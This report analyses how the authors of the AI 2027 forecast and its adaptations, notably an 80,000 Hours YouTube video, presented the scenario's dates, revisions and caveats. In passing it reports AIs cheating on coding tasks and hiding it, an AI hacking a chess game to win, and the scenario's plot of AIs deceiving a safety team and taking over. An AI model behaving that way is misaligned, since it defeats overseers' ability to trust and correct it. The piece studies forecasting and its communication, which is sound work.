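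- The length of coding task that AIs could handle grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model in which events go as fast as in the scenario. Against the mistaken graph, the figure was 0.66.

A person who had saved the faulty graph would have concluded that AI was a third behind schedule on METR's measure, when it was slightly ahead of what the authors' model implied.

The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Lifland averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%, but he considered this a worse indicator. Most of the predictions that could not be quantified seemed on schedule. AI agents had struggled to gain wide use as personal assistants, while the use of coding agents grew rapidly. The race between American companies was closer than in AI 2027, with a lead of up to two months instead of three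 to nine.

"Uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software research, scored badly because the authors overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. METR had not yet published its trial. Their eventual estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of that year. The AI Futures Project thinks the grade was arguably too harsh, because uplift did grow during 2025. But the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, so overestimating the starting point was a serious error.

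In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and put the pace at roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. The increase does not mean progress had accelerated by that much, because the authors had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and had split uplift inside companies from uplift for the public. They also found clear misses in the chapter on mid-2026. China had not merged its AI projects or made acquiring chips a national priority, and AI was much less prominent in the public opinion survey they used than the scenario had predicted.

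To turn a pace into a date, the authors start from publication in April 2025 (2025.25) and stretch the time until the automated coder arrives in the story, at the start of 2027:

date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ pace.

At a 75% pace this gives mid-2027, at 65% the end of 2027, and at 60% early 2028. In the February post, Lifland used the 65% pace to place the story's year-long climb to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. He then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

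The authors graded their own forecasts, though they published the spreadsheet. A bigger weakness is that the calculation assumes the pace will stay constant. The graded chapters extended existing trends, so they were better grounded than the rest. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace on those trends is decent evidence about the next year, but much weaker evidence about how quickly AI will improve once it does most of the research.

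### The reversal of April 2026

On 2 April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The subtitle of the announcement was "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The AI Futures Project listed four main reasons:

1. METR had published a new version of its time horizon measurements, with a faster trend.
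2. There was data on newer models, among them Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
3. Both authors now thought that task lengths were doubling faster. Their estimate had been 5.5 months, and it became 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
4. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the task length he required of an automated coder from three years to one.

Reducing the required task length from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a little over six months, so on a simple extrapolation this judgement alone could account for more than a third of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast. It is also the hardest of the four to check, because nobody has measured what length of task an automated coder must be able to do.

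The authors also cited supporting evidence from outside the tests. Nine months after its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Some researchers at AI companies still said, publicly and privately, that they expected AI research to be automated even earlier than the authors did. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave these researchers' views only a little weight, because many other researchers expected it to happen later.

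The milestone stayed the same, so the revision reflected a change of mind, based on new measurements and a new judgement about what they meant. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved earlier by a similar amount, undoing more than half of the delay he had added since publication.

### The August 2026 update

The August 2026 update moved the authors' dates only slightly earlier but made a bigger change to their methods. Until then, their model had used METR's time horizons to estimate when coding would be fully automated. The AI Futures Project added two alternatives, one based on coding uplift and the other on the leading AI company's revenue, and each forecaster combined the three using their own weights.

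The authors prefer to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they track the amount above 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives the spring of 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the same calculation gives late 2027.

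The inputs are very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average speedup of four times in April 2026, but the authors expect them to exaggerate. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which is probably an underestimate. One reader raised a more basic objection, that making programmers faster is different from replacing them. If a small part of the job still needs a person, a company can't fire its programmers. A 20-fold speedup implies that the human part has shrunk to at most 5% of the original work, but that 5% could be indispensable.

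Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had produced it, because the same people chose the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted they might have been biased. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he set his own numbers.

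The forecasters still adjusted the model's output by hand. Kokotajlo moved its date for the automated coder one month earlier because of the 75% pace. Lifland moved it later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead, who was publishing his own forecasts for the first time, thought the model's forecasts were overconfident. He lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%.

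The update also limited the forecasts to the case where AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", so they do not account for slowdowns caused by, for example, governments. The authors admitted that they had been unclear about this before. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but the authors had not thought much about them, and some had explicitly excluded them.

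Assuming that nobody holds development back can change a forecast date considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2028 on that assumption, but also sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out that date. The overall chance of an automated coder by mid-2028 is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so the median that allows for a slowdown is later than mid-2028. If the forecaster had allowed for a slowdown in April but not in August, the published date would have moved earlier even though the forecaster's views had not changed.

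## What the authors told interviewers, and why they kept the year 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, moved his median forecast for AGI to 2028 two months before AI 2027 came out. But in the week of its release, Kevin Roose of the New York Times quoted him predicting AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

### Roose's article

The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) is a reprint of Roose's article, which he wrote after visiting Kokotajlo and Lifland at their office in Berkeley. Kokotajlo's sentence about AI that is better than humans at everything begins with "We predict", and its only hedge is "or so". Such an AI is far beyond a superhuman coder, and in the race ending it arrives in December 2027. Kokotajlo was giving the plot's date as a forecast, although his own median implied that AGI would probably arrive after 2027. Perhaps he meant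 "or so" to cover the extra year, but a reader had no way of knowing that.

Kokotajlo was a little more cautious when he wrote the four milestones and their dates on a whiteboard for Roose. He expected a superhuman coder in early 2027 if current trends held, a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of the year, and a superintelligent AI researcher in "late 2027 or early 2028", with superintelligence soon after. The scenario puts the last two in November and December 2027, so he was allowing a few more months. Roose also wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence in the next two to three years, which means between April 2027 and April 2028. That roughly matched Kokotajlo's forecast but not that of Lifland, whose median was 2031 and whom Roose quoted in the same article.

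In two later online comments, Kokotajlo wrote that he had told Roose about his somewhat longer timelines. In one, he added that he had explained the difference between the median and the mode, and that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it. Roose's article uses neither term and doesn't mention a median of 2028. Kokotajlo may still be right, since reporters use only a small part of a long conversation, and "early 2028" may be left over from his explanation. But he gave this account while answering people who doubted that AI 2027 had reflected his views, and the article doesn't confirm it. Even if Roose did leave out the explanation, the statement that needed explaining came from Kokotajlo.

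Roose was careful about other things, and he made clear that experts did not agree on 2027. He called AI 2027 a "detailed fictional scenario" and compared it to rigorously researched science fiction that used the group's best guesses as plot points. He quoted Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the forecast wasn't grounded in scientific evidence. Roose himself doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence.

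Roose wrote that the scenario ends in late 2027, with Agent-4 threatening to go rogue, which left out both of its endings. When he asked what life would be like in 2030, Kokotajlo described a good version, in which most people's lives were largely unchanged, and a bad one, in which "the people would be dead". Readers of the article could therefore learn that either outcome was possible, and would not have dated human extinction to 2027.

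### Launch day: a podcast and a blog post

On the day AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo and Alexander appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's technology podcast. In his description of the episode, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Patel writes that they go through every month until "the 2027 intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AIs speed up AI research, which produces better AIs, which speed it up further. He treats the explosion as an event with a known date, though he also calls AI 2027 a "scenario planning document".

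Alexander told Patel that the project had two aims. The easy one was to tell a concrete story, so that AGI within a few years would feel less absurd to people who had only seen chatbots. Of the hard one, he said "we also want to be right", then joked that the median outcome for a forecast like this is total humiliation. He also said they named the scenario after 2027 because that is when, in the story, better coding agents start to produce results and the intelligence explosion gets going. That reason comes from the plot, and a listener couldn't learn from it how likely the authors thought 2027 was.

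Early in the conversation, Alexander teased Kokotajlo for answering every reason for delay with ten reasons why things could go faster. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario was trying to be "sort of like our median guess" and could be wrong in either direction. He probably meant the pace of progress, which the authors considered close to their median. But listeners could easily have applied the remark to the dates, which were not the authors' median.

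Alexander was much clearer roughly an hour later, when he said he saw only about a 20% chance of things going as fast as in the scenario. He called the timeline "Daniel's estimate", not his own median, and said he was defending it against a hypothetical sceptic who ruled it out completely. He said this as an aside, in a discussion of whether AIs could build a Dyson sphere (a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy) within five years.

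Patel's listeners also heard about both endings and about a large disagreement over the danger. Kokotajlo put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 70%, while Alexander put it at about 20%, the lowest on the team. Alexander added that many of the futures in which humanity survives would still be bad. Judged by the five questions, a long podcast did better than a newspaper article, mostly because it was longer.

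Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten was more direct than either interview. He asked whether the authors really thought things would move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". He explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the previous summer. The authors had kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". The others, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about 80% of the futures they considered would go more slowly. This fits the 20% he gave Patel.

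On launch day, Alexander, the group's best-known member, told his readers about the mode, the later median and the authors' disagreement in a single paragraph. That makes it hard to accuse the group of hiding these points. But the paragraph was on his own blog, and visitors to the AI 2027 website had only footnote 1 and the supplement.

### What Kokotajlo corrected, and what he let stand

In May 2025, Kokotajlo appeared on the podcast of Ross Douthat, a New York Times opinion columnist. The newspaper's headline was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) introduced a forecast that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us", either bringing a strange utopia or threatening to kill everyone. His introduction was more cautious than the headline because he said "may" and included both outcomes.

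Kokotajlo thanked Douthat for the introduction without disputing it. But when Douthat turned to the content of the forecast, Kokotajlo first said that the future was very hard to predict and that this was "just one particular scenario", a best guess that could turn out too fast or too slow. His current guess was "more like 2028 instead of 2027". Douthat joked that an extra year of human civilisation was very exciting, and Kokotajlo went on to the plot.

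This was an unprompted correction, near the start of an interview for a very large audience, and it is strong evidence against the idea that he wanted people to believe the 2027 date. But the word "currently" suggested that he had changed his mind since publishing the scenario, when he had done so in February, before it came out. A few sentences later he also went back to saying "we predict", about AIs being able to automate the job of software engineers in early 2027, so listeners heard the later date only once, as a caveat, before hearing the story's dates as predictions.

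Kokotajlo also accepted some of Douthat's summaries. When he said that most jobs would be safe at first, Douthat added "For 18 months", and Kokotajlo answered "Exactly". While discussing the arms race with China, he said that AI 2027 "is a forecast, but it's not a recommendation". When they reached the race ending, he said that the AIs kill all the humans but didn't mention that this happens in 2030.

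Douthat was not very attached to the year, and asked about an AI takeover "whether it happens in 2027 or 2037". He argued that land, supply chains and local politics would slow the robots down. He guessed it would take five to ten years to go from a superintelligence designing a robot plumber to large numbers of factories producing them. Kokotajlo thought that reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster, because governments racing against China would remove the obstacles.

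The day after the interview appeared, the Times sent out a newsletter about it by Douthat (2025), *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*, which described a forecast of an intelligence explosion "in the next two years". Counted from May 2025, that is even earlier than superintelligence arrives in the race ending. Kokotajlo had supplied the early date in Roose's article, but he corrected it in this interview, telling Douthat that his own guess was 2028. Readers could find that in the transcript, but the Times still used 2027 in both the interview's headline and the newsletter's title. It was the obvious year to put in a headline because it was in the scenario's name.

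In another interview, with Kevin Frazier for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo said that by "forecast" he meant that he and his co-authors had written down their best guess at the most likely continuation at each point in AI 2027, rather than just making up an interesting story. This is a much weaker claim than the one in Roose's article, because a long series of steps can be unlikely as a whole even if each step is likely.

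It can also add up to an early date, as the researcher who complained about footnote 1 had argued. Lifland told AXRP that if some very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave it out every time. But over two years the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%.

Lifland worried about making the story too normal, but the same reasoning applies to delays. In an online discussion of the choice of year, one reader compared it to planning a project. The listed steps might add up to four months, but a realistic estimate is six because something usually goes wrong. A story made of steps resembles the four-month plan. The person he was answering replied that 2027 is then the date if everything goes faster than expected, which seems a fair description of a scenario that Alexander placed at the 80th percentile.

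### How the year was chosen and kept

Lifland wrote the first version of what became AI 2027 in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. The year came from Kokotajlo, whose median forecast was 2027 at the time. As Lifland recalled on AXRP, Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things apart from long tasks, where they have to plan, notice their mistakes and change course. Companies had not yet done much training on such tasks, so a few orders of magnitude more might be enough. Every benchmark Kokotajlo knew of would also reach its maximum score by about 2027 if its trend continued.

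The authors therefore did not derive the date from the published timelines supplement, which they finished after choosing 2027. Kokotajlo later wrote that a "very crude" early version of one of its models had informed his median, along with the arguments about training. The group worked on the scenario and the supplements in parallel for months. By his account, the finished timelines models served mainly as a check, and the authors would have rewritten the story if the results had convinced them that 2027 was implausible.

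The authors had a full draft by December 2024 and spent the next few months revising it, during which Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028. He said they considered setting everything about a year later, but decided that the rewriting would take too long and that the story's implications would be the same either way. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making AI progress twice as fast or twice as slow, would have been quite a lot of work. The computing figures were easy to adjust, but the timing of events was not.

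In a separate online exchange, Lifland wrote that AI 2027 was ultimately supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. The others thought 2027 was plausible enough to help. Lifland later added that it probably would have been reasonable to push for a date between his view and Kokotajlo's, but that he hadn't really considered it.

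The authors' statements at launch, before the criticism, are better evidence than their later ones, because people answering critics have a reason to remember their decisions as more deliberate than they were. The next table gives the earliest statement discussed here for each part of the story.

| Claim | Earliest statement |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began and 2028 at launch | Alexander on launch day, Astral Codex Ten |
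| 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year | Alexander on launch day, Astral Codex Ten |
| Changing the year would have been annoying | Alexander on launch day, Astral Codex Ten |
| The dates were Kokotajlo's, not an average of the authors' views | Alexander on launch day, to Patel |
| The authors considered a rewrite and thought it would not affect the implications | Kokotajlo, in a later reply |
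| Kokotajlo explained mode and median to Roose | Kokotajlo, in a later reply |
| The authors did not explicitly choose 2027 to attract attention | Lifland, in a later reply |

The launch-day statements alone show that the authors knew the story was set earlier than their median forecasts, and that they kept 2027 partly because they still considered it the most likely year and partly to save work. The later claims are plausible but depend on memory. Alexander's "annoying" does fit what Kokotajlo wrote about the effort a rewrite would take.

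Whether a rewrite would have changed the implications depends on the reader. A government that would prepare for superintelligence in December 2027 should do much the same for December 2028. But a newspaper reader who mainly remembers the year would have remembered a different one. Moving the story to 2028 would also have matched only Kokotajlo's median, since Lifland's was three years later than that.

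The work involved in a rewrite also does not explain everything the authors left unchanged. They could have kept the plot in 2027 and put one sentence about their later medians in the main text of the introduction, as they eventually did in November 2025. They could also have chosen a title without a year.

### The dispute over the title

The authors used a survey to help choose the title. Kokotajlo's first choice was *What 2027 Looks Like*, named after his 2021 piece, and his second was *Crunchtime 2027*. His third, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, was the only one without a year, and he now thinks it is the only one of the three that would have been better than *AI 2027*. He had earlier told a critic that he preferred this title and argued for it for a while, but when another reader asked about it, he looked up the survey and found that he had ranked it third. Both may be true, since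 people change their minds during a discussion.

The critic, whom the authors had consulted early in the project, accused them of "pretending to be a prophet" and of giving up their credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain. Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have changed the title if the critic had objected before launch, though he acknowledged they had never asked about it.

Another reader worried that if 2027 passed without superhuman AI, many people would say that these forecasters are always wrong and ignore the rest of the argument. He thought the authors would have lost little by picking a later year, because superhuman AI in 2030 already sounds like science fiction to most people. Since Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, this reader would have chosen 2029 or 2030, and he found it "a bit disingenuous" to use the most likely year. A different reader made the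 opposite point, that it can be prudent to warn people about a serious danger that could come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

Lifland answered that the most likely year is a fair choice if it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are transparent about it. He gave some weight to telling people that things could get crazy very soon, but was not sure this had affected the decision.

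Kokotajlo also defended the title in November 2025, saying that each author had given 2027 at least a 10% chance and that his own figure for the end of 2027 was about 40%. The story easily passes Lifland's test at Kokotajlo's 40% and also passes at Alexander's 20%, but an author who gave only a 10% chance of things moving this fast would fall outside the range. Kokotajlo gave his numbers seven months after launch, but 40% is consistent with the 2028 median that Alexander had reported on the first day. In the 2026 AXRP interview, Lifland said he thought Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 was still about 20%.

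A 40% chance is a good reason to write a scenario about 2027 and put the year in the title, but it is weak support for telling a reporter "We predict" that AIs will be better than humans at everything by the end of that year.

The transparency requirement is harder to meet than the percentile range. Alexander was transparent in his launch post and Kokotajlo was fairly transparent with Douthat, but the website's explanation was in a footnote. The title also reaches more people than any of these explanations, since people can hear of *AI 2027* without ever opening the website.

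One commenter thought the authors' timelines were too aggressive but was not worried about the title. He argued that if AI has obviously become more than a normal technology by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against them, and if it hasn't, calling it *AI 2029* would not have helped. His argument leaves out an intermediate case, in which progress is fast but the main milestones arrive between 2028 and 2030. The warning would then have been largely right, but people might still dismiss it in early 2028 because the year in the title had passed. This case is quite plausible, because the authors' own medians for full coding automation fall in that period.

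On AXRP, Lifland conceded that the name had contributed to people focusing on the timelines "more than we anticipated". He still thought the overall effect was good, because many people had learned that AGI could come quickly, which was part of the authors' message. But some had fixated on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast.

Lifland said the authors wrote two endings partly out of worry that a single ending would make them seem more confident about the plot than they were, but they took no similar precaution with the year.

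## The 80,000 Hours video and other YouTube adaptations

Floyd's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* (2025) is a 35-minute YouTube video that tells the story of AI 2027 with both of its endings. It came out on 9 July 2025, three months after the original, on AI in Context, a new channel from 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems. By March 2026 the video had more than 10 million views. Many of its viewers probably never saw the original, since about a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks.

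Aric Floyd, a former actor, presents the video and wrote it with its director, Phoebe Brooks. Kokotajlo gave them an interview. The video's YouTube description, which Video Highlight's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* reproduces, lists Kokotajlo, Lifland and six others under special thanks. The makers could easily have asked both authors what they believed about the date, though this doesn't show that either author approved the script.

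### The opening

Floyd begins, as the AI 2027 website does, with the claim that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. He praises the research and lists four things Kokotajlo got right in 2021. Within the first 75 seconds, he also tells viewers that Kokotajlo gamed out "a month by month prediction of the next few years of AI progress", and that "it predicts the extinction of the human race. Unless we make different choices", according to the script on 80,000 Hours' podcast.

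Floyd used the word "prediction", as the authors had on their own website, and Kokotajlo talked the same way to reporters. But "month by month" makes the claim sound more precise than the authors thought it was, especially for the period after 2026.

The sentence about extinction presents the race ending as the default outcome. The authors found that ending more plausible when they wrote it, and Kokotajlo thought a catastrophe was likely. But Alexander did not, and a viewer who heard only the opening would think the whole group expected humanity to die out.

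The phrase "unless we make different choices" limits only the claim about the ending. Floyd gives no reason in the opening to doubt the dates.

His list of Kokotajlo's successes is almost the same as the one on the AI 2027 website, with "the rise of chatbots" in place of inference scaling. He leaves out the authors' admission that the 2021 piece also got many things wrong.

### What changed in the story

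Floyd keeps most of the plot unchanged, including the theft of Agent-2, the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 and the 6–4 votes. The table shows how he treats the events that matter most for dating the story, and two that he exaggerates.

| Event | *AI 2027* | The video |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses in 2026 | Turmoil among junior programmers | AI replaces workers in "basically any job that can be done through a computer" |
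| Protests in 2026 | 10,000 people in Washington | Major protests across the US |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| AI better than any human at AI research | September 2027 | Two months after July 2027 |
| Superintelligence, race ending | December 2027 | By 2028 |
| Treaty between the US and China, race ending | 2029 | 2028 |
| Human extinction, race ending | Mid-2030, by biological weapons | "Eventually", with no weapons |
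| Superintelligence, slowdown ending | April 2028 | By 2028 |

Floyd describes the March 2027 milestone carefully. He calls Agent-3 a superhuman *coder* and doesn't call it AGI. He explains that it beats the best software engineers as a chess program beats grandmasters, though perhaps not yet by as much. Earlier in the video he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, but he never says when it arrives in the story. His first takeaway at the end is that "AGI could be here soon". Viewers have to work out how this relates to the dates for the coder and the later agents, and could easily conclude that AI 2027 predicted AGI for 2027.

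The deaths in the video are much less violent than in the original. Floyd says, "There's no sudden apocalypse." In his version, Consensus-1 uses up the planet's resources for its own purposes, and humans die out because they are in the way. The makers removed the most frightening scene, which people who accuse the video of scaremongering may not know.

However, the video gives no year for the extinction, and the last date Floyd mentions before it is 2028, so a viewer could reasonably place the deaths in 2028 or 2029. The AI Futures Project's own short summary has the same problem.

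The video's exaggerations about jobs and protests concern 2026, only months after its release. They make the near future look more dramatic than the authors expected, in the part of the story the authors considered best grounded.

Floyd mostly narrates in the present tense, as AI 2027 does. He sometimes adds "in this scenario" or says that the scenario "imagines" something, which makes clear that he is telling a story. But in an aside almost twelve minutes in, he says that the part about AIs deceiving people may seem far-fetched but is "actually one of the most grounded". He mentions an AI that hacked a computer to win at chess, and AIs that cheated on coding tasks and learned to hide it. These examples show that current systems sometimes cheat, but they are much weaker evidence that a system in 2027 would hide its goals from an entire safety team, as the plot requires.

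### Where the caveats come

The description divides the video into chapters with start times, which makes it possible to place each passage that limits the claim.

| Chapter begins | What limits the claim |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Humanity goes extinct "unless we make different choices" |
| 1:15 | At the end of the chapter, a speaker says that nobody knows how the trends in AI will interact, and that thinking it through in detail is a way to start |
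| 3:53 | Floyd says that the scenario "imagines" the events of 2025 |
| 17:53 | At about 20:00, one of the authors describes the future as a branching structure, of which they could afford to write only "one and a half" branches |
| 24:08 | The slowdown ending |
| 26:30 | Floyd thinks it "very unlikely" that events will go exactly as the authors wrote, and says that the scenario "is not prophecy"; several experts disagree with parts of it |
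| 29:04 | Floyd says that unexpected events will make some of the scenario turn out to be false |

The video does very well at presenting both endings and making clear which one the authors found more plausible. The race ending takes four minutes, and the slowdown ending takes a little under two and a half. Floyd introduces the race ending as the authors' best guess, and the author in the clip explains how they arrived at it. The video even mentions that the better ending leaves about ten people in control of the most powerful AI.

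The video's strongest caveats come after the story ends, and most people had stopped watching by then. Chana Messinger, who had access to YouTube's figures as its executive producer, reported in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (December 2025) that the average viewer watched 29% of the video, or about ten of its 35 minutes. At that point in the story it is February 2027, and China has just stolen Agent-2.

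An average can hide a lot of variation, since some people leave within seconds and others stay to the end. But it still sets a limit on how many can have reached a given point. Suppose that people watch from the beginning without skipping, and let *p* be the share of views that get to 26:30, where Floyd starts discussing how seriously to take the scenario. Each of these views adds at least 26.5 minutes to the total, so

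26.5 × *p* ≤ 0.29 × 35, which gives *p* ≤ 0.38.

At least 62% of views therefore ended before Floyd said that the scenario was not prophecy. The real share must be higher, because 38% of views could have reached that point only if all the others had ended immediately. By the same method, at most 42% of views reached the slowdown ending.

This is partly a result of telling a story, since a storyteller can hardly discuss the ending before the plot. But the caveat about the date could have come in the first minute without spoiling anything.

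### The missing medians

Floyd never tells viewers that 2027 was the lead author's most likely year and was earlier than the authors' median forecasts. The words "mode" and "median" appear in neither the podcast version of the script nor Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, an automatic transcript of the video. He also doesn't mention that the authors disagreed with one another.

The nearest he comes is in the chapter that starts at 26:30, where he plays short clips of people who object to AI 2027:

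- One finds the slowdown ending implausible because it makes alignment look too easy, and compares it to a fantasy story.
- Another thinks that the public would never accept either ending, so both would require democracy to collapse first.
- A third has heard for 12 to 15 years that AGI is just around the corner, and expects all this to take at least a decade and probably much longer.
- A fourth objection is that no trend shows directly when full automation will come. The speaker expects a slower rise to superintelligence and guesses "more like 2031".

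This is a good selection, better than in many news articles. But Floyd then concludes that none of these experts doubts a "wild future", and that they disagree only about whether today's kindergartners will graduate from college before it happens. A child who was five in 2025 would usually graduate in about 2042. Two of the objections aren't about timing, though. One expert thinks alignment is harder than in the story, which would make the danger worse. Another expects the public to resist, and so questions whether either ending could happen.

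The summary also understates the range of expert opinion. In the 2023 survey of AI academics mentioned earlier, the median date for AGI was later than that graduation under either definition.

The video presents the guess of 2031 as a criticism of AI 2027, but 2031 was also Lifland's median for AGI when AI 2027 came out. The two dates may refer to slightly different milestones, but someone who watches this part will think the authors disagree with the 2031 date. The video could have included the two authors' medians in a few seconds.

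The video's makers knew about this. Under "Further reading and watching", the description includes a link labelled "The lead author's change in median forecast to 2028", beside another to an update of the authors' timelines model. The label could mislead people, because Kokotajlo had already moved to 2028 before AI 2027 was published. The link also helps only viewers who open the description and know what a median forecast is. It may not have been there on the first day, because the description advertises the team's second video and so must have been edited after launch.

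80,000 Hours had another chance to explain the date on its podcast, when the host, Luisa Rodriguez, interviewed Kokotajlo and played the audio of the whole video. She introduced AI 2027 as a "narrative forecast" of how the world "might" get to AGI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. "Might" is an improvement on "predicts", although AGI isn't among the milestones dated in AI 2027's table. When the audio ended, the conversation turned straight to whether China could steal a leading company's model. Kokotajlo did not begin by correcting the video, although he had begun by correcting Douthat.

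He told Rodriguez that part of the motivation for AI 2027 was "to sort of wake up the world" to what many people at AI companies expected. The video serves that aim well, and that doesn't depend much on whether viewers learn the authors' median forecasts.

### Cost and reach

The makers expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but the video had 8.9 million by December 2025. (The table in Messinger's retrospective dates this figure December 2024, which must be a typo, since the video didn't exist yet.) The video also brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers, and 97.3% of the people who rated it gave it a like.

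It took nine weeks to make. Writing the script took three to four weeks, filming took three days, and editing took another four and a half weeks. Direct costs were about $50,000 and the staff worked for about 450 hours. Messinger estimates the total at $160,000, which implies that she valued an hour of staff time at nearly $250. Viewers watched for about 1.4 million hours, so the cost was

$160,000 ÷ 1,400,000 ≈ $0.11 per hour.

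She is much less sure how valuable an hour of watching is. She estimates that it is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, because viewers are less likely to be in the organisation's target audience and probably pay less attention. The equivalent of one hour of reading would therefore cost between $0.33 and $33. She thinks even $33 compares well with other programmes the organisation considers worthwhile.

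Messinger attributes the video's success partly to the organisation's newsletter, which goes to 500,000 people and supplied the first viewers. YouTube later showed the video to strangers, who were even more likely to click on it. She also credits the cinematic look, which was partly an accident, since the team had planned a plainer video. She thinks the topic was probably a major factor too, because AI 2027 had also drawn unusually large audiences to other channels and to the BBC.

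Another reason on her list is "credibility signals", meaning citations of serious researchers. The first minute includes praise for the authors, a list of Kokotajlo's successes and a reference to the world's most cited computer scientist. These signals give people a reason to watch a new channel, but they also make viewers more likely to take the dates as the considered opinion of experts.

Her lessons for later videos are mostly about production. The team was still writing the script at the last minute, which led to reshoots and extra voiceovers. In response, 80,000 Hours was hiring writers and trying a much longer writing period for its third video. She wants to launch midweek and coordinate better between teams. She doesn't know what the team should ask viewers to do next.

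None of the lessons is about how to present a forecast. When a reader asked what the videos were supposed to achieve, Messinger replied that the team did not yet have a final measure of success, so it did not know how much impact it was having. Views and watch hours can indicate that people enjoyed the story, but not whether they understood how likely the authors thought it was.

### The criticism

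A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to, argued that the video leaves out three caveats that anyone presenting AI 2027 ought to emphasise. The first is that the conclusions depend on the authors' intuitions, so people who don't share them have little reason to accept the forecast. The second is that the authors' modelling choices largely determine the results of the timelines model, whatever data they use. The third is that the forecast extrapolates METR's time horizons, which some researchers consider too flawed for this purpose.

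The complaint about intuitions is fair. Floyd calls AI 2027 "thoroughly researched" and never explains how much of the forecast is judgement. Lifland himself agreed in his exchange with titotal that the choice of curve in the model was fairly arbitrary.

The other two caveats matter less for this video because Floyd presents neither the model nor METR's graph. The date did not come from the published models either, because the authors chose it before finishing them. Someone who rejected both the model and the graph would still have to answer Floyd's other reasons for expecting AGI soon.

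The critic also objected that the video suggests most AI experts agree with AI 2027. He cited a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Floyd's first takeaway for viewers is nearly the opposite, that there seems to be "no grand discovery, no fundamental challenge that needs to be solved".

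That takeaway goes further than Kokotajlo does. He told Rodriguez on the same podcast episode that he expects companies to automate AI research first, and that the automated research will then produce the "paradigm shifts" people are talking about. He thinks discoveries are still necessary and that AIs will make them. This is a better answer to the survey than Floyd's, because an expert can doubt that scaling alone will lead to AGI and still worry about AIs that do research.

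Another forum user defended AI 2027 against such complaints. In his experience, people who publish made-up numbers include about a dozen caveats, and readers ignore them all and then accuse the writers of claiming to be rigorous. This may be a good defence of the original, but it doesn't apply to the video, which leaves out the caveats.

A third user thought the "research-based" presentation had become absurd within months, once the authors "pushed back" their prediction to 2029. Kokotajlo did move his AGI median to the end of 2029 in August 2025, but from 2028. If the user was counting from 2027, the omission of the 2028 median made a revision of about a year and a half look longer, even to someone who followed these debates closely.

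Another dispute was over whether to tell a story at all. When the makers announced the channel, they wrote that they wanted something compelling for people who didn't yet know or trust them. They thought a video on why AI might threaten humanity's existence would depend more on existing trust. One reader wrote that he had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions requires more trust in the presenter than an abstract argument whose assumptions and alternatives are visible.

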